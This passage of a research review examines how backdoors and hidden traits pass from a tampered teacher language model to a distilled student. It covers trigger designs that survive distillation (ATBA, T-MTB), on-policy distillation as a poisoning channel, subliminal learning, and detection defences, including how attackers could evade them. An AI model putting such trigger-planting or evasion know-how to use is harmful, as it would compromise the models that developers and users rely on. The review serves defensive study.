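W2SDefense needs clean data and BeDKD needs some of the poisoned data, but many developers have neither. They download a large language model that someone else trained, have it answer prompts, and train a smaller model, the student, on the answers or on the large model's output probabilities. If an attacker has tampered with the large model, the harm to the student depends on what the prompts contain, how the student is trained, and whether both models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, or base.

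### Rare triggers mostly stay behind

Attackers usually choose a rare string as the trigger for a language model, because a common one would set off the backdoor by accident. Rarity also keeps the trigger out of the distillation set. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* took six Llama 2 models from earlier research, each backdoored to answer harmful requests when its trigger was present, and distilled each into a clean Llama 2. The prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions that hardly ever contain the triggers. The students' ASR was between 0.7% and 5.7%, compared with harmful answers to between 1.3% and 4.3% of the requests without the trigger.

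Five of these six results are weak evidence, because the teachers' own ASR was only 10–37% and a perfect copy would not have scored much higher. The sixth teacher had an ASR of 93.3%, and its student had 2.0%. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its teachers responded to a rare trigger at least 96% of the time on average. When no distillation prompt contained the trigger, the students reacted to it no more often than to other short strings.

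### Attackers who plan for distillation

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapts ADBA's surrogate student to text classification. Its attack, ATBA, uses the surrogate's gradients to revise the words of the trigger. The attacker has to know a lot about the victim. The paper assumes that the victim distils on the attacker's dataset, which the attacker can publish alongside the teacher, and uses the same type of network.

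Three teachers, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, were each distilled into three smaller students, which were tested on five tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) in the students ranged from 60.0% to 99.8%. The paper's text gives the range as 70–99%, but six of the 45 results are below 70%. On product reviews, the ASR of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students.

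Much of ATBA's success may come from the trigger words rather than the teacher. Cheng and colleagues report that the trigger stays active even when the teacher is clean. When they varied the temperature and the weight on soft labels, student ASR ranged from about 50% to 90%, and no setting gave a lower ASR than training without distillation. The trigger for product reviews was two favourable-sounding words, which could push a clean classifier towards "positive". Wang and Zhao raised the same objection against ADBA. Cheng and colleagues do not report how ATBA performs when the victim uses a different dataset.

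*Pay Attention to the Triggers* presents T-MTB, an attack on models that write free text. Its trigger is a set of ordinary words that are each common in the distillation set but rarely occur together. Suppose the attacker trains a teacher to answer in French when three particular words are all present. Given an instruction with just one of them, the teacher still answers in English, but it might raise the probability of a French opening from 0.0001 to 0.01. A student that matches these probabilities over thousands of instructions can learn that each word makes French slightly more likely, and these effects add up when all three words appear. BackWeak uses similar small shifts in image classifiers.

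An experiment with the distillation set supports this account. The researchers removed every instruction containing any of the trigger words, and transfer became stronger as they gradually put those instructions back. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words.

The attacker has to anticipate the distillation set, but only approximately. The table shows the results of preparing for Alpaca alone and of preparing for all four datasets in the test. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

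| Student's dataset | Harmful answers, clean teacher and no trigger | ASR, harmful answers, prepared for Alpaca | ASR, harmful answers, prepared for all four | ASR, French, prepared for Alpaca | ASR, French, prepared for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general) | 10.0% | 23.9% | 14.4% | 62.8% | 12.9% |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 9.0% | 7.8% | 47.2% | 13.4% | 62.1% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 9.0% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 50.2% | 22.4% |
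| OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics) | 20.0% | 24.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% | 0.8% |

When the attacker prepared for Alpaca and the victim used one of the other three datasets, the two datasets had little in common beyond being in English. The French backdoor still transferred, with an ASR between 10.6% and 50.2%, while students of a clean teacher never answered in French. Triggers prepared for mathematics did not transfer well to the other domains.

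The paper also claims that the attack transfers to unexpected datasets when the goal is harmful answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two of the three harmful-answer rates with the trigger, 7.8% and 8.9%, are slightly below the rate for students of a clean teacher without it. The trigger still had some effect, because these two students gave harmful answers only about 2% of the time without it. The attacker had trained the teacher to refuse harmful requests without the trigger, which probably made its students safer than usual in ordinary use.

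Preparing for more datasets helped the attacker on some and hurt on others. The highest rate of harmful answers, 59.9%, came from a student trained on ShareGPT when the attacker had prepared for every dataset except mathematics. But the French backdoor almost failed on mathematics even when the attacker had prepared for it.

The victim's training settings also mattered, although the attacker doesn't control them. When the student trained with LoRA on Alpaca, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the ASR for harmful answers from 22.9% to 48.2%, while the student's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 60% to 58%.

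### When the teacher scores the student's own text

In the methods described so far, the student trains on a fixed set of texts. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes its own answer to each prompt. At every position in that answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. Developers like this method because the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Some also use it for safety training, with a teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests.

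If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the student's answer, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. Suppose a student starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time. Without the trigger, a backdoored teacher gives the same probabilities, so the divergence is zero. With the trigger, the teacher gives 5% and 95%, and the divergence is about 2.8. The student can reduce it only by moving towards "Sure". An attacker therefore needs some triggered prompts in the victim's collection, but no harmful answers to go with them.

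In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher's backdoor passes to its student. They used four pairs of models, the largest being a Qwen3 teacher with 32 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. When 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, the attack success rate on the student was between 31.7% and 71.7%. At 2%, it exceeded 60% in several pairs and reached 89.2% in one.

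To check whether the student was reinforcing its own occasional harmful answers, they then discarded every such answer before the teacher scored it. The backdoor still transferred, and the ASR rose with trigger exposure much as before. The example above suggests that this happens because the loss includes the teacher's probabilities, which favour "Sure" even at the position where the student writes "Sorry".

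Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied teachers that refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They used Qwen2.5 models and added triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones at rates from 1% to 10%. When teacher and student had the same base model, a 3% rate produced an attack success rate (ASR) of about 67% with 3 billion parameters and 50% with 7 billion. When a larger model taught a smaller one, the ASR stayed near zero at the 3% rate. At 10%, it reached about 98% for a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.5-billion student, and 52% for a 7-billion teacher with a 3-billion student. The students gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

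Low rates of poisoning only delayed the backdoor in most cases. Luo and colleagues extended training to 16 epochs without adding any triggered prompts:

| Teacher and student (billions of parameters) | Triggered prompts | ASR earlier in training | ASR after 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1% | near 0 at epoch 8 | about 67% |
| 7 and 7 | 1% | low until the last two epochs | 27% |
| 3 and 1.5 | 3% | near 0 at epoch 8 | about 81% |
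| 7 and 3 | 5% | near 0 at epoch 4 | about 87% |

The 1% in the first two rows is ten prompts. With models of different sizes, ten prompts had almost no effect, even after 16 epochs.

These results also help to reconcile the two studies. Fu and colleagues needed only 0.5% exposure for pairs of different sizes, while Luo and colleagues saw no effect at 3% in their standard runs. The studies used different models, triggers and numbers of training steps. How often the student trains on triggered prompts probably matters more than their share of the collection. A developer cannot treat any particular percentage as safe.

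The choice of loss also affects how readily a backdoor transfers. Computing the full divergence takes a lot of memory, so many developers include only the $k$ tokens to which the student gives the highest probability, or only the token it generated. If a backdoored teacher gives "Sure" a high probability, this acts directly on that word only if the student already ranks it highly or generates it. With models of 3 billion parameters and ten triggered prompts, the ASR passed 40% by epoch 12 when the loss covered the top 4 or 16 tokens, but was still near zero when it covered only the generated token. Luo and colleagues slowed the backdoor further by capping how much the teacher's probability for any one token could change the student. They call this Lazy Defense and acknowledge that it does not reliably prevent transfer.

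Fu and colleagues propose a more selective defence. It replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and asks the teacher for its probabilities on both versions. If the probabilities differ too much, the student learns from the rewritten version. This reduced the ASR from 89.2% to 15.0%, compared with 30.8% for the best of four existing defences. But the defence assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word. T-MTB builds its trigger from common words, so an attacker who knew about the defence could use the same method to evade it.

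### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

A student may respond to the trigger without having inherited its teacher's backdoor. If some distillation prompts contain the trigger, a backdoored teacher will answer them with the target behaviour, and the student could learn the connection from those examples as it would from any poisoned dataset. Sumit and colleagues set out to distinguish this kind of learning from inheritance.

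The trigger was a rare two-letter string, and the target response was a fixed refusal. The backdoor was planted in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and each was distilled into a smaller model of the same family on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. Two kinds of reference student served as comparisons.

- The no-teacher student trained on the same prompts with answers written by people. For the 150 triggered prompts, the answer was the fixed refusal.
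- The text-only student trained on the teacher's answers but not on its probabilities.

Selectivity is how often a model gives the refusal when the trigger is present minus how often it does so for six other two-letter strings. It can be far lower than the ASR. When the trigger came at the end of the instruction, Qwen teachers refused 99.5% of the time, but they also refused 99.0% of the time for the other strings, so their selectivity was only 0.005.

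| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | No-teacher student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at the end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, random position | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, random position | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 examples alone as they did with a teacher. The Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, learned nothing useful without its teacher. When the trigger was in random positions, the teacher made a large difference for Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

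The teacher influenced the Qwen student mostly through its text. With the trigger at the end, the text-only student had a selectivity of 0.398, about three quarters of the way from the no-teacher student to the distilled one. Both reference students were trained on the same refusal for the same 150 prompts, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a related model is easier for a student to fit than human writing, which may leave more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

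The student's backdoor could also be narrower than the teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also responded to it 44–89% of the time when it appeared inside the instruction. Their students responded to it there only 10–14% of the time, but 85–88% of the time when it came at the end, as it had in their own training data. An auditor who tested the trigger only inside the instruction would have thought these students nearly clean.

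The "no teacher" finding is that, for some models, the 150 refusals cause most of the damage, and an attacker who can insert them directly does not need the teacher. A backdoored teacher can still be harmful, because in ordinary distillation it writes those refusals.

This weakens some of the earlier evidence more than the rest. Fu and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with three methods that use fixed teacher answers. Those three methods reached an ASR of 53–62% at 2% exposure, but their training text included the teacher's answers to triggered prompts, so a no-teacher student might have reached nearly the same ASR. The on-policy result is more secure because nobody supplied harmful answers. Fu and colleagues also averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for each triggered prompt with those for its clean version, and gave the student this average for both. The difference between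 the student's triggered and untriggered behaviour almost disappeared, which shows that the difference had come from the teacher.

The backdoor transfer in T-MTB is also hard to explain by the training examples alone, because the complete trigger rarely appears in the distillation set. ATBA already had a comparison without a teacher in its students trained without distillation, and the trigger apparently worked on them about half the time.

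### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Besides a response to a trigger, a teacher can pass on traits through text that has nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output and fine-tuned a student on it, and the student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. The effect also occurs with program code and written reasoning, and it can transmit harmful dispositions. It works most reliably when teacher and student share a base model.

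Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two models start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Real training takes many larger steps, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict which traits will transfer.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction. They computed one for the teacher by averaging over many prompts $x$:

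$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ gives the activations at one layer, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is an instruction such as "You love cats", and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral one. Suppose the vector for cats also makes the digit 7 slightly more likely in that model. The teacher's numbers then contain a few too many sevens. A student with the same base can fit these numbers by learning the same vector, which also makes it express more fondness for cats. In a different model, the vector for cats may have no connection with sevens, so learning to write more of them would not change what it says about cats.

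In the experiments, fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a direction close to $v_T$. When Blank and colleagues removed $v_T$ from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost nothing transferred. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed over half of the trait, so a single vector explains much of the effect but perhaps not all. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four animals, adding it to the original model did not change the model's preferences, and the students did not learn to prefer those animals either.

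Subliminal learning is also brittle. Blank and colleagues observed it only with low-rank training such as LoRA, not when they trained all the weights. It failed with plain gradient descent because a few very large gradients outweighed the small, consistent signal from the trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports other researchers' finding that the trait disappears when the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request) differs between training and testing.

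This brittleness may offer less protection than it seems, because a dataset that looks harmless under one training method can transmit a trait under another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found datasets that had no visible effect on the student but still contained enough information to identify the trait. Adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training, or training only the table that turns tokens into numbers, strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in models that had seemed immune.

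### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

Some methods for preventing subliminal learning require the defender to know which trait the teacher has. One adds the instruction that gave the teacher the trait to the student's training prompts, so that the student can fit the data without changing its weights. A developer who suspects the teacher usually does not know which trait to look for, and two methods from 2026 are meant to identify it.

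The method from Hu and colleagues, called SALVE, searches for the instruction that the teacher was given. If the teacher answered prompts $x$ under a hidden instruction $s^*$, the average loss of the original model under another instruction $s$ is

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]$$

The divergence is zero when $s$ is the hidden instruction, so the instruction that best predicts the data should resemble the hidden one. SALVE first finds a list of numbers that acts as an instruction, then has the model describe it in sentences and keeps those that best predict the data. On number sequences from teachers with a preference for one of four animals, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with seven for the best existing method.

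SALVE also worked when Hu and colleagues mixed the teacher's data with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when they biased the teacher with a steering vector instead of an instruction. A backdoor might be even harder to find, because SALVE searches for one instruction that explains the whole dataset, and a backdoor affects very few of the answers.

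Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and records how the weights change each time. They assume that the trait affects every dataset similarly, while useful skills vary between datasets. They estimate the trait's direction as proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how the changes vary across datasets.

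For example, suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 in the direction of programming skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards programming. But the variances are 0.02 and 6, so dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for programming, and the trait now has the larger value.

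The defender can then exaggerate this direction to see what the trait is, or remove it. Egan and colleagues report that STIFLE recovered animal preferences that had not been specified in advance and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. They describe it as a screening method because it always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find.

An attacker could evade STIFLE by making the trait appear in only some kinds of data. Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait would be less dangerous because students would not acquire it reliably. Their argument is reasonable for a general disposition, but a backdoor is meant to stay inactive on almost all inputs and can do harm because of that.

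### Filtering the outputs or changing the base model

Filtering the teacher's outputs helps when the target behaviour appears in them. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the 150 refusals were visible in the data, and the rare trigger did not transfer without triggered prompts. Output filtering would do little against T-MTB, whose teacher answers nearly all the distillation prompts normally. Subliminal learning experiments filter the data by design, and the learning still occurs. In on-policy distillation, discarding the student's harmful answers did not stop the backdoor. The defender would therefore have to screen the prompts, and as few as ten triggered prompts in about a thousand can matter.

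A developer could also train on the teacher's text and ignore its probabilities. This should weaken T-MTB, because a small change in probability rarely changes which word the teacher outputs. This defence is less complete against triggered prompts, on which text-only Qwen students still refused 62% of the time, compared with 95% for fully distilled students.

Changing the base model defends better against subliminal traits than against backdoors. Blank and colleagues steered the OLMo model with its own vector for a trait and found that this made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the influence of the same trait. This fits the general failure of traits to transfer between unrelated models. However, Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which traits did cross between models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics.

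*Pay Attention to the Triggers* provides the most direct test of whether a student inherits the teacher's backdoor, distilling a backdoored Llama 2 into both another Llama 2 and a Mistral model.

| Student | Harmful answers, without and with the trigger | French answers, without and with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.1%, 25.3% | 1.9%, 62.8% |
| Mistral | 21.1%, 20.7% | 3.3%, 68.6% |

The French backdoor worked at least as well in Mistral, although the Llama 2 figures for this backdoor are identical to the Llama 3 figures in the main experiment, which may be a copying error. The backdoor for harmful answers did not transfer to Mistral, which gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the requests with or without the trigger. The developer would therefore still have had an unsafe model.

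The on-policy experiments did not include students from a different family. Luo and colleagues found that models of different sizes needed more triggered prompts or longer training than models with the same base, so changing the base may delay the backdoor's transfer. To find out what the teacher contributed, a developer can train a second student on the same prompts without the teacher, as Sumit and colleagues did, and compare how the two students respond to unusual strings in several positions.
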